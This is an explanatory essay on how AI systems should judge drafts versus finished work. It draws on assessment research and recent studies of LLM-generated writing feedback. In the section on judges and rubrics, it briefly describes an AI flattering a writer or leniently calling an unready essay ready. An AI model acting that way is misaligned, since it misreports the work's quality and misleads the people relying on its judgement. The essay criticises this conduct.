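# How AI should judge drafts and finished work

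## What changes when the work is still a draft?

People often ask AI systems to judge unfinished work. A student pastes half an essay into a chatbot and asks whether it is any good. A programmer wants comments on code that does not run yet, and a researcher wants to know whether a paper would get past a journal's referees. The same comments, mark or verdict can be right at one stage of the work and wrong at another. A list of forty misspelt words helps a writer who is about to send an essay off, but does little for one who is going to cut half the paragraphs they appear in.

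A draft is work that its author still intends to change, while finished work is work that its author intends to submit, publish or merge (add to the shared version of a program) as it stands, however polished or rough it is. An AI that has only the text may therefore be unable to tell which it is reading.

### Formative and summative assessment

Education researchers have studied this problem since the 1960s, and their two main terms are useful well outside schools. Formative assessment means judging work to improve it while it can still change, and summative assessment means judging it to record how good it is. Brookhart and DePascale (2025), in *Assessment to Inform Teaching and Learning*, likewise distinguish assessments by their primary purpose, which is either to inform teaching and learning or to certify what someone has learned. Clinton and Hattie (2024), in *Revisiting and Expanding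 Scriven’s Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation*, repeat an everyday example from the evaluation researcher Robert Stake, in which a cook tasting the soup is doing formative assessment and the guests tasting it are doing summative assessment.

The terms "formative" and "summative" come from an argument about school curricula. In 1963 the psychologist Lee Cronbach argued that evaluation does more good when it improves a course still in development than when it appraises a product already on the market. The philosopher Michael Scriven replied in 1967. *Die Methodologie der Evaluation* (Scriven, 1972), the German version of that reply, separates the goal of evaluation from its roles. The goal is always to find out how well something works, whether it beats the alternatives and whether it justifies its cost, and this applies equally to a coffee machine, a house plan or a curriculum.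 The roles vary. In the formative role, the results stay with the people developing the curriculum, who use them to improve it. In the summative role, the results go to outsiders, such as school officials deciding whether to adopt it.

Scriven did not accept that the formative role matters more. His counterexample was a successful but racist set of primary-school readers from the late 1950s, which schools dropped only after a negative summative evaluation. He thought people stressed the constructive side of evaluation so heavily because they wanted to calm teachers who were afraid of it. He called the motive well-meant but the result harmful, because it left out that evaluation includes a verdict on merit. A chatbot makes the same mistake when it encourages a nervous writer but leaves out the verdict.

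Bennett's *Formative assessment* (2011) recounts how Benjamin Bloom, an American educational psychologist, took the terms "formative" and "summative" from the evaluation of programmes and applied them to students. In a 1969 passage that appears in *From formative evaluation to formative assessment*, a MESHGuides research summary for teachers, Bloom thought formative classroom tests were more effective when teachers kept them separate from grading. In 1971, he and two colleagues defined summative tests as those given at the end of a unit or course, according to the Education University of Hong Kong's *Assessment for Learning*. Clinton and Hattie report that Scriven objected to the idea that a test is itself formative or summative. Any test result can serve either purpose. Bennett adds that a good assessment usually serves both, one primarily and the other secondarily.

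The fullest early account of formative judgement, *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems* (Sadler, 1989), distinguishes it from summative judgement by purpose and effect rather than timing. Sadler wanted to explain why students often failed to improve even when teachers gave them regular, accurate judgements of their work. He argued that improvement needs three things at once: the learner has to know the standard, compare the present work with it, and do something that narrows the gap. He borrowed a strict definition of feedback, under which information about the gap counts only if someone uses it to alter the gap. He called anything else "dangling data", and gave a summary grade as one example. An AI that tells a writer only "6 out of 10" may have measured the work correctly and still have given no feedback in this sense. *The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley,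 2007) turns much the same idea into three questions for the learner: where am I going, how am I going, and where to next?

Drafts still need to be judged as carefully as finished work. Clinton and Hattie call it a common fallacy that formative evaluation can be more informal than summative evaluation. A wrong judgment can lead to a revision that makes the draft worse, just as a cook who misjudges the salt will correct the soup in the wrong direction. Scriven even wanted formative evaluators to provide what he called "early-warning summative", which is advance notice of the likely final verdict.

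### Readiness and the bar

An early warning of that kind needs a standard to measure the draft against. The bar is the named standard a piece of work has to meet, such as a journal's acceptance standard or the one a software project's maintainers apply before merging a change. Readiness is whether the work meets its bar now and, if not, what is missing.

Suppose a writer hopes to publish an opinion essay in a student newspaper, arguing that a city should stop charging bus fares. The idea is sound, but the writer predicts in the second paragraph that thousands of drivers will switch to the bus, then claims in the fifth that the scheme will cost little because passenger numbers will hardly change. The essay also has about forty typos. The newspaper's editor wants a clear claim, a coherent argument and clean copy.

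The same draft is good for one evening's work and already good enough to bring to a tutorial, where the tutor asks only for a claim and some reasons, but it isn't good enough for the newspaper. If someone asks an AI "is it good?" without naming a standard, the AI has to pick one, and if it replies "this is strong", the person can't tell which one it picked.

Marks from human teachers have the same problem. Brookhart and DePascale cite a 1994 study by Waltman and Frisbie in which parents and fourth-graders believed, on average, that the average mathematics grade was a C+, when it was actually a B. A parent who believed this would think a B was above average. Teachers' own standards aren't fixed either. Sadler notes that teachers find it hard to judge one piece in isolation, and that they base their sense of what is excellent or barely satisfactory partly on the other work they are marking.

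Whether an essay is ready also depends on when it is judged. The essay may be better by tomorrow, and the standard may change, as it does when schools expect more of students each year.

### Four statements that feedback runs together

A single comment on a piece of work can mix up four different statements:

1. how much effort or progress the person has made;
2. how good the work is now;
3. whether the work meets its bar;
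4. what to do next.

"Great work, nearly there!" might mean that the writer has tried hard, that the essay is good, or that the newspaper will probably take it. Any of these can be true without the others. A beginner may spend three months on a research paper and improve it greatly, yet the paper may still be weak and well below the journal's standard. Praise for the progress is then accurate, but "send it in" is bad advice. An experienced columnist may write 1,400 excellent words in an hour for a page that has room for 800. Her piece is good and took little effort, but she should not send it yet because it is too long.

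A draft that meets the requirements isn't necessarily ready to hand in. If a course asks only for 300 words on the topic, a dull page typed in ten minutes is enough, but a student who has a week left and wants to learn to write would be wrong to hand it in. It can also be right to advise a student to hand in a hasty, poor essay that is going to fail, if the deadline is one minute away and a missing essay scores zero.

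Teachers mix the statements too, often for kind reasons. Brookhart and DePascale report that measurement specialists advise against counting effort in grades, but teachers still do it. In research by Randall and Engelhard, low-achieving, low-ability students who worked hard and behaved well received an average grade of C+. Grades still depend mainly on achievement, and some teachers count effort for the respectable reason that they see engagement as part of the purpose of school. But nobody can tell from the C+ alone whether the student can do the mathematics. Standards-based grading, a recent American reform, addresses this by reporting achievement separately from effort and behaviour.

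Sadler describes a similar but smaller case, in which a student asked to identify the theme of a novel instead retells the story, rather well. Some teachers give partial credit. Sadler thought this undermines learning in the long run because it gives the student less reason to attempt the task actually set, even if it seems fair to a hard worker. An accurate reply would acknowledge the work, say that the retelling is well made but does not answer the question, and explain what a theme is.

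### The same essay, two weeks and one hour before the deadline

Suppose the writer shows the bus essay to an AI two weeks before the newspaper's deadline, and shows it again, unchanged, one hour before the deadline.

| | Two weeks before | One hour before |
|---|---|---|
| Effort and progress | A complete first version | The same version, with no progress since |
| Quality now | Sound idea, contradictory argument, many typing errors | The same |
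| Meets the newspaper's bar? | No | No |
| What to do next | Find out whether passenger numbers would rise, then rebuild the argument on the answer; leave the typing errors for later | Cut the passage that causes the contradiction, correct the typing errors, reread, then decide whether to send it |

The essay's quality hasn't changed, and neither has the verdict against the bar. An AI would misreport the essay if it raised the earlier score because "it's only a draft" or lowered the later one because time was short. The time left does change the advice. With two weeks left, the writer can look for figures from cities that have tried free buses, and may replace whole paragraphs along with their typing errors. Hamilton College's *Promoting Real Revisions of Early Drafts*, a guide for teaching staff, therefore recommends commenting on argument and structure in early drafts rather than copy-editing.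 East Carolina University's *Responding to Student Writing* gives similar advice, drawing on a 1982 study of teachers' comments by Nancy Sommers.

With an hour left, there is no time for research, but deleting the promise that the scheme will cost little takes only a minute. The essay will then have less substance, but it will be consistent. The typing errors now matter a good deal because the editor will see them. If the essay doesn't work without the deleted passage, the best advice may be to ask for more time or wait for the next issue.

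To give either piece of advice, the AI needs to know what standard the essay must meet and how much time the writer has left. The essay doesn't contain this information, so the AI has to ask if the writer hasn't provided it.

### Judges, rubrics and the two errors

An LLM judge is a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that someone has asked to score, grade or accept work. In 1989 Sadler thought that automating feedback on complex work would probably fail because the criteria are many, fuzzy and interrelated. He counted at least fifty in published sources for written composition alone. Language models now produce such feedback in seconds, but its accuracy and usefulness remain open questions.

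A rubric is a written list of criteria with a description of each level of performance. A student newspaper's rubric might have one line for argument, from "two main claims contradict each other" to "every step supports the conclusion", and another for clean copy. A rubric describes much of the standard, though perhaps not all of it. Sadler points out that work can look acceptable on each criterion and still be unsatisfactory overall, because several shortfalls too small to notice can add up to an obvious one.

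Leniency is a rater's steady tendency to score higher than a reference standard, and severity is the tendency to score lower. If experienced editors agree on 2 out of 5 for the bus essay, an LLM judge that gives it 3, and gives most other essays about a point more than the editors do, is lenient. A single high mark would not show leniency, since it might be a mistake. Human markers have the same tendencies, and according to Sadler, these almost invariably appear even when a teacher has looked through the whole pile before grading. Both terms describe marks rather than tone, so a judge that writes friendly comments can still be severe.

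One way an AI can misjudge the bus essay is to tell the writer, an hour before the deadline, that it is ready when it isn't. The editor then rejects the essay or, worse, prints it with its flaws. This can happen because the AI is too lenient, flatters the writer, or comments on the writer's effort when asked whether the essay is ready.

An AI can also treat a draft as a failed final version. Two weeks before the deadline, it gives the essay 2 out of 5 and lists forty corrections without saying which problem to tackle first. The mark may already be accurate, so a more accurate scale would not help. The writer spends the evening correcting spelling in paragraphs that should be cut, or drops a sound idea. Students can make the same mistake about their own drafts. Gottschalk and Hjortshoj, two writing teachers quoted by Hamilton College, observed that students who regard their drafts as virtually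 finished are reluctant to change more than the teacher prescribes. Making the AI harsher might stop it from passing the essay an hour before the deadline, but the writer with two weeks left would get a lower mark and still not know where to start.

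## What should comments on a draft address?

Writing teachers gave students long, unsorted lists of corrections decades before AI did. Nancy Sommers studied the habit for a year with two colleagues, Lil Brannon and Cyril Knoblauch, and published the results in 1982 as *Responding to Student Writing*. They read the comments that 35 teachers at New York University and the University of Oklahoma wrote on first and second drafts, and interviewed some of the teachers and their students. All 35 also commented on the same three student essays.

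The researchers typed one of those essays into Writer's Workbench, a set of 23 Bell Laboratories programs that checked spelling, punctuation, wordy phrases and sentence length. The results came back within minutes, and Sommers found their language calm and reasonable, in sharp contrast to the hostility of most of the teachers' comments. In 1982, software could already give feedback in a better tone than many teachers did, although it covered only the surface of the writing.

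### Comments that treat a draft as finished

Sommers's main criticism was that teachers commented on first drafts as if they were justifying a grade. On one student's paragraph about the Super Bowl, the teacher corrected and tightened the sentences between the lines, then told the student in the margin to develop the paragraph and make it more interesting. Editing makes sense if the paragraph will stay roughly as it is, but developing it will change it, so a student who follows both instructions may polish a sentence and then delete it.

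The teachers also didn't rank their comments by importance. One told a student to check his commas and semicolons and, in the same sentence, to "think more about what you are thinking about". Many comments were so general that they could have applied to any essay. Students said that when they revised, a note such as "choose precise language" left them to guess which language was imprecise.

Students often changed only what the teacher had marked, even when they sensed that the draft needed other changes. Some followed every comment and still produced a draft no better than the last, or worse.

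One essay in the study argued for building more nuclear power plants. Its opening paragraph ruled out coal because of environmentalists, and solar and wind because the technology wasn't ready, then complained that the public was too quick to reject nuclear power. The teacher told the student to follow the rules of the five-paragraph essay by announcing the subject at the start of the introduction and ending the introduction with a thesis sentence.

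The student could have done all this without addressing the main problem, which was that the essay made two conflicting arguments. One was that nuclear power is problematic, but the country has to use it because there is nothing better. The other was that nuclear power is quite safe and should be the main source of energy. A reader who accepts either argument will have reason to doubt the other.

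Sommers wanted the teacher to point out this break in the logic so that the student would have to deal with it. If nuclear power is the least bad choice, the student has to acknowledge its dangers and compare them properly with the drawbacks of coal, solar and wind. If it is safe, the student needs evidence of that, and the sentences dismissing the alternatives matter much less. Either argument would change much of the paragraph.

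Sommers doesn't count how many teachers made each mistake or score the revised drafts, so her essay is better evidence of how teachers comment than of what better comments would achieve. She later said the essay reflects "the absence of any 'real' students", and Rutz (2006) agrees in *Recovering the Conversation*. Although the researchers interviewed students, the essay mostly analyses marked pages and leaves out the classroom talk from which students would have learned how to interpret the marks.

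Rutz observed four first-year writing courses at the University of Minnesota and interviewed the teachers and students about the comments on particular drafts. One teacher marked recurring surface errors with codes that referred students to a writing handbook. His students understood that he wanted them to learn to use the handbook, though someone who saw only the comments might think he cared mainly about commas. One student sighed at the number of comma splices (sentences joined by only a comma) in her draft, but thought it better to look them up than to have him correct them. An AI that comments on a pasted draft has no history with the writer, so it needs to explain what its comments are for.

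### Larger problems first

Purpose, argument, evidence and structure are called higher-order concerns, as opposed to wording, grammar and formatting. Sommers thought comments on early drafts should address higher-order concerns first, partly because revision may remove the sentences a teacher has corrected. She also worried that students who see a first draft covered in corrections will think the errors matter more than they do at that stage.

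She recommended that teachers respond to a first or second draft as any reader would, by asking questions, saying where they are puzzled, and pointing to missing information or breaks in logic.

One good reason to break this order is a deadline that leaves no time for larger changes. Another is that a mistake in wording can be a mistake in the argument. In economics, "demand" means the whole relation between price and quantity, so a higher price reduces the quantity of water demanded but leaves demand unchanged. A student who writes that a tax on water reduces demand has made a conceptual mistake, and a teacher shouldn't save it for the final proofreading.

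A recurring error, such as the comma splice, is also worth mentioning early, because revision may remove the sentences that contain it, but the writer will repeat it in the new ones. Rutz's handbook teacher had a point about this. One comment that names the error and gives an example is enough, and the AI needn't mark every case.

Writers may also prefer to start with something easy. *Writing With Machines and Peers* (Zhu, Wang and Searsmith, 2025) followed ten graduate students who each revised a long paper after comments from an AI reviewer and then from classmates, who left about 41 comments on each paper. Some students first dealt with problems that several readers had raised, but two began with grammar and formatting to build momentum for the harder changes. The AI can still say which problem matters most and let the writer decide where to begin.

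### AI comments and teachers' comments on the same drafts

Comparisons with human tutors suggest that AI models don't reliably put the larger problems first. In *Boundary Conditions for LLM-Generated Feedback in Primary Writing*, Zhang, Hoang and colleagues (2026) took 56 drafts by Year 5 pupils, aged about ten, from an Australian online tutoring programme. Each draft already had comments from a tutor, and the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write a second set. Four English specialists then rated both sets without knowing which was which. They rated the tutors' comments 0.43 points more helpful on a five-point scale, but the differences on most other measures were small. The specialists often described the AI comments as clear but generic and focused on the surface, and some didn't fit the pupil's draft.

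The result is limited because the model dates from April 2024 and, except for two practice examples, only one specialist rated each pair of comments. The tutors also weren't always better at seeing the larger problem. For one very long story, a specialist complained that the AI had missed structure and content, but also wanted the tutor to say more about organising ideas.

Newer models look better when their instructions keep them to the argument. In *FOXGLOVE*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 14 trained writing instructors and four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to comment on 69 argumentative essays by American students in their last year of school. Each comment on a passage had to address one of five parts of an argument, such as a claim or its evidence, which ruled out comments on spelling. The instructors and the models distributed these comments similarly across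 the five parts, with about 40% on claims.

An instructor's and a model's comments on the same essay covered overlapping sentences 18% of the time, about as often as two instructors' comments did (17%). The instructors and models also ranked their three most urgent comments on each essay, which is close to the order of importance that Sommers had looked for. When any two of them had ranked comments on overlapping sentences, they gave the same rank in 38.5% of cases, compared with about a third expected by chance. Experts may therefore have no single agreed order for an AI to copy, at least for essays like these.

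The models were also less selective. Instructors highlighted 43% of the average essay, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each highlighted more than 80%. The four models' comments were much harder to read than the instructors' and averaged 87 words, compared with 38. A student who receives long comments on four-fifths of an essay has the same problem as one who receives forty corrections, even if every comment is about the argument.

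Two other instructors rated 105 of these comments without knowing their source, and scored the models higher on everything except tone. For comments on particular passages, the widest gap was in specificity, where the models scored 3.8 out of 5 and the instructors 2.0. Much of that gap came from length, and it fell from 1.85 points to 0.45 when Liu and colleagues adjusted for word count. No student used the comments to revise.

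### Writor, a system built on tutors' practice

Software can impose the order that a model doesn't follow by itself. Four of the same researchers tried this with a prototype called Writor, described in *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (Liu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026). They modelled it on university writing centres, where tutors talk to students about their drafts and try not to rewrite them. The researchers first interviewed ten tutors. One said they never offer a student more than four words in a row, because students seize on any complete sentence. Two ask students to close their laptops and explain their ideas aloud.

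Writor begins by asking what the task is, who will read the text and what the writer wants to improve. It suggests goals based on the answers, and the writer chooses among them or adds others. It then selects higher-order topics that fit the goals, finds the relevant sentences, and comments on them with a question, an example or a reader's reaction. The first round contains at most five criticisms and three pieces of praise, so the writer doesn't face a long list. Writor's instructions forbid it from producing text that the writer could paste into the draft.

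In the researchers' own checks, all 24 topics that Writor chose across four texts were higher-order ones, as intended, even though it runs on a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. It is less clear whether its comments help. Thirty writing instructors, tutors and AI researchers tried it, and those who rated its overall helpfulness gave it an average of 3 out of 5. Participants generally thought its feedback was better than other AI tools' and worse than instructors' or writing-centre tutors', but they had no other comments on the same text to compare. Most used sample texts, and the researchers didn't test whether students wrote better drafts with it.

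### The FeedbackWriter trial

Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, measured what students did with comments on their drafts. They ran a randomised trial with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan in early 2025. The students wrote two essays and revised each one after a teaching assistant commented on the first draft. For the first essay, the researchers randomly assigned the teaching assistants and their classes either to FeedbackWriter, an AI system that suggests comments, or to a similar tool without AI. The groups swapped tools for the second essay. Both groups of teaching assistants had the same detailed rubrics and collection of comments from earlier terms.

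For each item in the rubric, FeedbackWriter uses GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to find the relevant sentences, judge whether the essay meets the item, and draft a comment. The comment is praise if the essay meets the item, and otherwise a hint that shouldn't give away the answer. The assistant can use, edit or ignore the comment, and the student sees only what the assistant includes.

The rubrics were about economics rather than prose. One item required students to explain that buyers and sellers share the burden of a tax. For a student who had discussed only consumers, the system suggested the question "Who is bearing the burden of the tax?" Its comments also tended to fit the essay better than the assistants' own comments. On an essay about the price of insulin, the AI-assisted comment asked what would happen if insulin were priced at its marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit).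 A comment from the other group on the same rubric item told the student to consider the solutions discussed in class. Sommers said a teacher could stamp that kind of remark on any essay.

Students who received the AI-assisted comments wrote better final drafts. After adjusting for first-draft quality and other differences, Lu and colleagues found a gain of five percentage points, or about two more rubric items. The effect size was 0.50, roughly enough to move an average student to the 70th percentile. Without the adjustment, the final drafts were only two points apart. Average scores rose from 47% to 69% with FeedbackWriter and from 50% to 67% without it.

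GPT-4o also scored the essays, using the same procedure that had produced the suggestions. A human expert who checked 60 essays agreed with 84.6% of its judgements on individual rubric items, which is reasonable but does not rule out bias. Students whose comments reflected GPT-4o's interpretation of the rubric may have had an advantage when it scored the essays.

The trial tested AI suggestions that trained assistants had filtered, and no group received AI comments directly. The assistants overruled 11.3% of FeedbackWriter's judgements. It handles each rubric item separately, so a student who has misunderstood a central concept may get several small comments about the resulting errors. Assistants sometimes replaced these with one comment about the concept itself. Because both groups received comments on content, the trial can't show whether such comments work better than grammar corrections.

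The assistants who used FeedbackWriter commented differently on first and final drafts, as these averages per essay show:

| | All comments | AI criticism used | AI praise used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1, first draft | 10.5 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| Essay 1, final draft | 5.3 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Essay 2, first draft | 15.1 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Essay 2, final draft | 4.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The assistants wrote at least twice as many comments when the student could still act on them as they did on final drafts, where some also deleted the AI's suggestions about next steps. The teachers Sommers studied hadn't made this adjustment.

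The researchers also found that each additional AI criticism an assistant used was associated with a final score about half a percentage point higher, while additional AI praise made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence that praise is useless. The assistants chose how many comments of each kind to add, and may have written more criticism for students they thought would use it. They also used hardly any AI praise on the first essay, which makes its effect hard to detect. And because the system offers praise only where the essay already meets the rubric, the praise gives students little to revise.

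### Better drafts and lasting learning

A student can improve a draft without learning much that carries over to other work. The day after the final drafts were due, students in the Michigan trial could take an optional quiz on the economics in the essay. Those who had received AI-assisted comments averaged 59% and the others 56%, a difference that was not significant in the adjusted analysis. Lu and colleagues suggest that one revision gives students too little practice with each idea, since an essay may require a concept only once. The trial therefore supports using AI-assisted comments to improve a second draft, but not yet to teach economics.

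A much larger school project had mixed results even for the second draft. No More Marking's *Is AI feedback true but useless?* reports on nearly 9,000 pupils aged 10 and 11 at 211 schools. They wrote a creative response to a picture, received a mixture of human and AI feedback a couple of weeks later, and redrafted it. The average score rose by an effect size of about 0.2, but only 64% of pupils improved. The organisation, which sells assessments to schools, describes no comparison group that redrafted without feedback, so ordinary teaching or having a second try may explain some of the rise.

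The 36% who didn't improve aren't clear evidence of harm either, because marks for writing vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose every pupil had really improved by 0.2 standard deviations, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.84, which would be respectable for a writing test. About a third of pupils would still have scored lower the second time.

Some pupils may also have read accurate comments and not known how to act on them. No More Marking tells a story from the education researcher Dylan Wiliam, who met a student whose feedback was to make his scientific investigations more systematic. When Wiliam asked what he would do differently, the student said he didn't know, and that if he had known how to be more systematic, he would have done it the first time.

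## Do grades and praise help someone who is still working?

Feedback on a draft often includes a grade, praise or both. A teacher might write "62" or "lovely work" on the page, and an AI can easily do the same. The writer can't tell from either one what to change. Grades and praise might still help by keeping the writer interested, or they might distract the writer from the comments.

### Butler's experiment with comments and grades

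In the most often cited study on this question, *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation* (1988), Butler randomly assigned twelve fifth- and sixth-grade classes in Israeli schools to receive comments, grades or both, with four classes in each group. She analysed the results of 132 pupils, who were nearly twelve on average. Half had school marks in the top quarter of their class and half in the bottom quarter.

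In the first session, the pupils made words from a set of letters and then thought of unusual uses for objects, without expecting any evaluation. Two days later they got this work back with their feedback and did two similar tasks, expecting the same kind of feedback. Three hours after that, they got that work back and did a third set of tasks, which the experimenters said nobody would evaluate.

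The comments were one sentence long. A pupil might read that he had thought of quite a few correct words and could perhaps think of more long ones. The grades ran from 40 to 99 on a normal curve, and the experimenters told pupils that grades showed how their work compared with their classmates'.

These are the average scores in the first and third sessions:

| | Words, high achievers | Words, low achievers | Ideas, high achievers | Ideas, low achievers |
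|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 18.8 → 24.3 | 10.1 → 13.5 | 19.4 → 25.0 | 10.3 → 14.3 |
| Grade only | 19.6 → 16.5 | 9.9 → 8.6 | 19.7 → 14.9 | 10.3 → 8.5 |
| Grade and comment | 19.6 → 11.8 | 9.6 → 5.8 | 18.7 → 15.0 | 10.1 → 9.2 |

Pupils who received only comments improved on both tasks, while those who received grades, with or without comments, got worse. On the word task, pupils who received both did worse than those who received only a grade. Interest stayed above 6 on a seven-point scale among pupils who received only comments, and fell below 5 in the other two groups.

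Butler's explanation was that a grade shifts pupils' attention from the task to how able they look. Pupils who got both a grade and a comment did seem to ignore the comment. Of the pupils advised to write more long words, 92% of those who received only comments did so in the last session, compared with 35% of those who also received a grade. That 35% was not much higher than the 25% for pupils whose comment had been about short words. Only 45% of the pupils who received both could later recall any part of their comment.

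Butler had published a similar experiment in 1987, with 200 pupils and a separate group that received standardised praise. Interest and performance in the last session were again highest after comments. Praise worked more like a grade, in that pupils who received either were more concerned with their ability and how they compared with others. Ryan and Deci (1989), in *Bridging the Research Traditions of Task/Ego Involvement and Intrinsic/Extrinsic Motivation*, found the data very interesting but thought Butler had misrepresented their theory, in which evaluation reduces interest when people feel controlled by it. If they are right, a mark that a writer asks for may do less harm than one a school imposes.

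### How far the result applies

The differences Butler found are surprisingly large. Among high achievers, the last word score was about two standard deviations lower with a grade and a comment than with a comment alone. She assigned whole classes to each kind of feedback but analysed the pupils as if she had assigned them individually. With only four classes in each group, one bored or unruly class could have affected the results, although the groups' scores were similar at the start.

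Guskey (2019), in *Grades Versus Comments*, complains that writers and consultants cite Butler's study to support "No grades, comments only!" though few seem to have read it. He points out that the grades ranked pupils against their classmates rather than measuring what they had learned. Butler never tried grades based on fixed criteria, or comments such as "This is one of the poorest papers in the class", and she left out the middle half of each class.

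Guskey also says that grades reduced interest only among low achievers, but that was true only while the pupils still expected more grades. When they no longer expected any, the high achievers who had received grades lost interest too, and their average rating fell from 6.4 at the start to 4.5.

His main objection matters for drafts because judging work against a fixed standard is different from ranking it. Telling a writer that an essay isn't ready for the newspaper because two of its claims conflict identifies a problem in the essay, while a 58 on a curve mostly reflects how other people did.

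There is some evidence that the type of feedback affects motivation. *The Effects of Social-Comparison Versus Mastery Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation* (Corpus, Ogle and Love-Geiger, 2006) describes a 1987 classroom study by Krampen, who gave pupils written feedback on exams. Low achievers were less motivated to improve when the feedback compared them with other pupils than when it used an objective standard. High achievers showed no such difference.

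Criticism in general may also do less harm than people fear. Fong, Patall and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Negative Feedback on Intrinsic Motivation*, combined 78 studies and found that negative feedback didn't reduce intrinsic motivation compared with neutral feedback or none. Fong's earlier dissertation, *The effect of negative feedback on motivation*, found that people were less motivated after negative feedback than after positive feedback, but the gap was smaller when the negative feedback used an objective standard or explained how to improve. The studies being compared also differed in other ways, so the smaller gap is only moderately good evidence for fixed standards.

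Benjamin Bloom, who brought the terms "formative" and "summative" into classrooms, wanted teachers to use both grades and comments. According to Kappan, an education magazine, he thought up to 95% of a class could earn an A under the right conditions. A teacher would tell a pupil who hadn't reached the standard "not yet", and explain what was missing and what to do about it. This feedback is close to a judgement of readiness, and we can't tell from Butler's experiment whether it would have harmed her pupils.

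### Later studies of grades and comments

*A meta-analysis on the impact of grades and comments on academic motivation* (Koenka, Linnenbrink-Garcia and colleagues, 2021) combined studies from primary and secondary schools. Pupils who received grades achieved less and had less healthy motivation than pupils who received comments. Graded pupils achieved more than those who received no feedback, but were less motivated. The analysis couldn't separate grades that ranked pupils from grades based on a fixed standard.

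Most of those studies treated grades and comments as alternatives. *Should You Show the Grade?* (Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias, 2026) describes a test of adding grades to comments. Over two months, 99 pupils aged 13 to 17 in Madrid did four history tasks and received written comments on each. Their teachers graded every task but showed them the grades in only one half of the study.

The pupils did worse and felt more anxious and disappointed when they began receiving grades after a period without them, and they did better when the grades stopped. Both effects had gone by the second task after each change. Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias conclude that the change had disturbed the pupils more than the grades had. Butler's experiment lasted only two days, so she may have measured a first reaction that would have faded. But someone who shows an AI a single draft has no time to get used to being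 graded, so that first reaction still matters for AI feedback.

The pupils in Madrid couldn't revise the work they had handed in. Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias think drafts are different, and call the evidence "fairly clear" that a grade on a draft distracts from the comments. They cite two studies, but only one supports this. Butler and Nisan (1986), in *Effects of No Feedback, Task-Related Comments, and Grades on Intrinsic Motivation*, gave 261 pupils comments, grades or nothing, so no pupil received both a grade and comments. In the other study, 464 college students wrote an essay, and detailed feedback improved their work most when it came without a grade or praise.

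### Average effects and harmful feedback

In 1996, Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi published one of the most thorough reviews of feedback research, covering 131 studies from schools and elsewhere. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) reports that the average effect of feedback in the 1996 review was 0.38 standard deviations and that about a third of the effects were negative.

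Kluger and DeNisi argued that feedback helps when it keeps people's attention on the task, and tends to fail when it moves their attention to themselves. If an AI points out that the second paragraph of the bus essay contradicts the fifth, the writer will probably reread both. If it calls the writer a natural, or says the essay is worse than most, the writer is more likely to wonder whether they are any good at writing.

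Hattie and Timperley reported a much larger average effect of 0.79 in 2007, and found that praise directed at the self was the least effective kind of feedback. They had averaged existing meta-analyses, so they counted some studies more than once. Hattie later worked with Wisniewski and another colleague to combine 435 of the original studies. After removing some extreme results, they found an average effect of 0.48. Of all the effects they collected, 17% were negative.

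The average effect varied widely between kinds of feedback. Rewards and punishments, which give the learner hardly any information, had an average effect of 0.24. Telling learners whether their answer was right and what the correct one was had an average effect of 0.46. The most informative feedback, which also covered how to do the task and how to keep track of one's own work, averaged 0.99. Rewards and punishments accounted for 86% of the cases in which feedback reduced motivation.

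These numbers are approximate. The 0.99 comes from only 42 effects, and Wisniewski and colleagues sorted feedback into types using the studies' abstracts. Published articles reported larger effects than dissertations, which suggests that some disappointing results were never published in a journal. Half the effects date from 1985 or earlier. The share of negative effects also only approximates the share of harmful feedback, because a small study of useful feedback can have a negative result by chance.

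In Butler's study, the pupils who received only a specific suggestion did best, which fits the general pattern. But the differences she found are several times larger than the average effect of feedback, so they are a poor guide to how much damage a mark will do.

### Praise for the person, the process and the product

Praise can be about the person ("You're a gifted writer"), the process ("Checking your claim against another city's figures was a good idea") or the product ("Your opening paragraph makes the claim clear"). Haimovitz and Corpus (2011) explain that process praise is about things people can generally control and change, such as effort and strategy, whereas person praise is about more stable traits.

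The best-known research on this, Mueller and Dweck's *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance* (1998), reports six studies with fifth-graders. After a first set of puzzles, the researchers told some children "You must be smart" and others "You must have worked hard" (as quoted in Scientific American's *Debate Arises over Teaching “Growth Mindsets” to Motivate Students*). Children praised for intelligence tended to choose easy problems next, while those praised for effort chose problems they could learn from. The children then did badly on harder puzzles, and those praised for intelligence gave up sooner, enjoyed the puzzles less and were more likely to think they lacked ability.

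Corpus and Lepper (2007) explain that a child who has learned that success comes from being clever may conclude from a failure that she isn't clever. If the same is true of writers, telling them they are talented is a bad way to prepare them for criticism of their drafts.

This famous finding is now less certain, because praise for intelligence didn't harm performance in three later replication studies with 624 children. But there is other evidence that praising the person harms persistence. Corpus and Good (2020) describe a 2010 experiment by Zentall and Morris in which kindergarten children persisted less even when only a quarter of the praise they received was about them personally.

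Whichever of these studies is right, an AI has a better reason to avoid praising the person. It has usually seen only one piece of the writer's work, and can't tell from that whether the writer is gifted.

Even a flattering comparison with other people is risky. Corpus and colleagues gave 86 children fairly easy puzzles, then praised some for beating other children ("Most kids don't do as well as that!") and others for mastering the puzzles ("You've really learned how to solve these!"). A third group received only their scores. The children then did a drawing task and got no feedback, which left them unsure how well they had done. Afterward, the children praised for mastery were more motivated than those given only scores, and the children praised for beating others were less motivated. Writers in the middle of a draft are often just as unsure how well they are doing.

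Specific praise for the work can help with revision because the writer learns what to keep, which they can't learn from a general comment like "This is strong." Someone who knows that the opening works is less likely to cut it while repairing the argument.

### Inflated praise

Inflated praise goes further than the work deserves. In a 2014 experiment by the psychologist Eddie Brummelman and colleagues, 240 children copied a Van Gogh painting and then received a note from someone they believed was a professional painter. The note called their picture beautiful, called it incredibly beautiful, or contained no praise. When the children then chose which pictures to copy next, those with low self-esteem chose easier ones after inflated praise, while those with high self-esteem chose harder ones.

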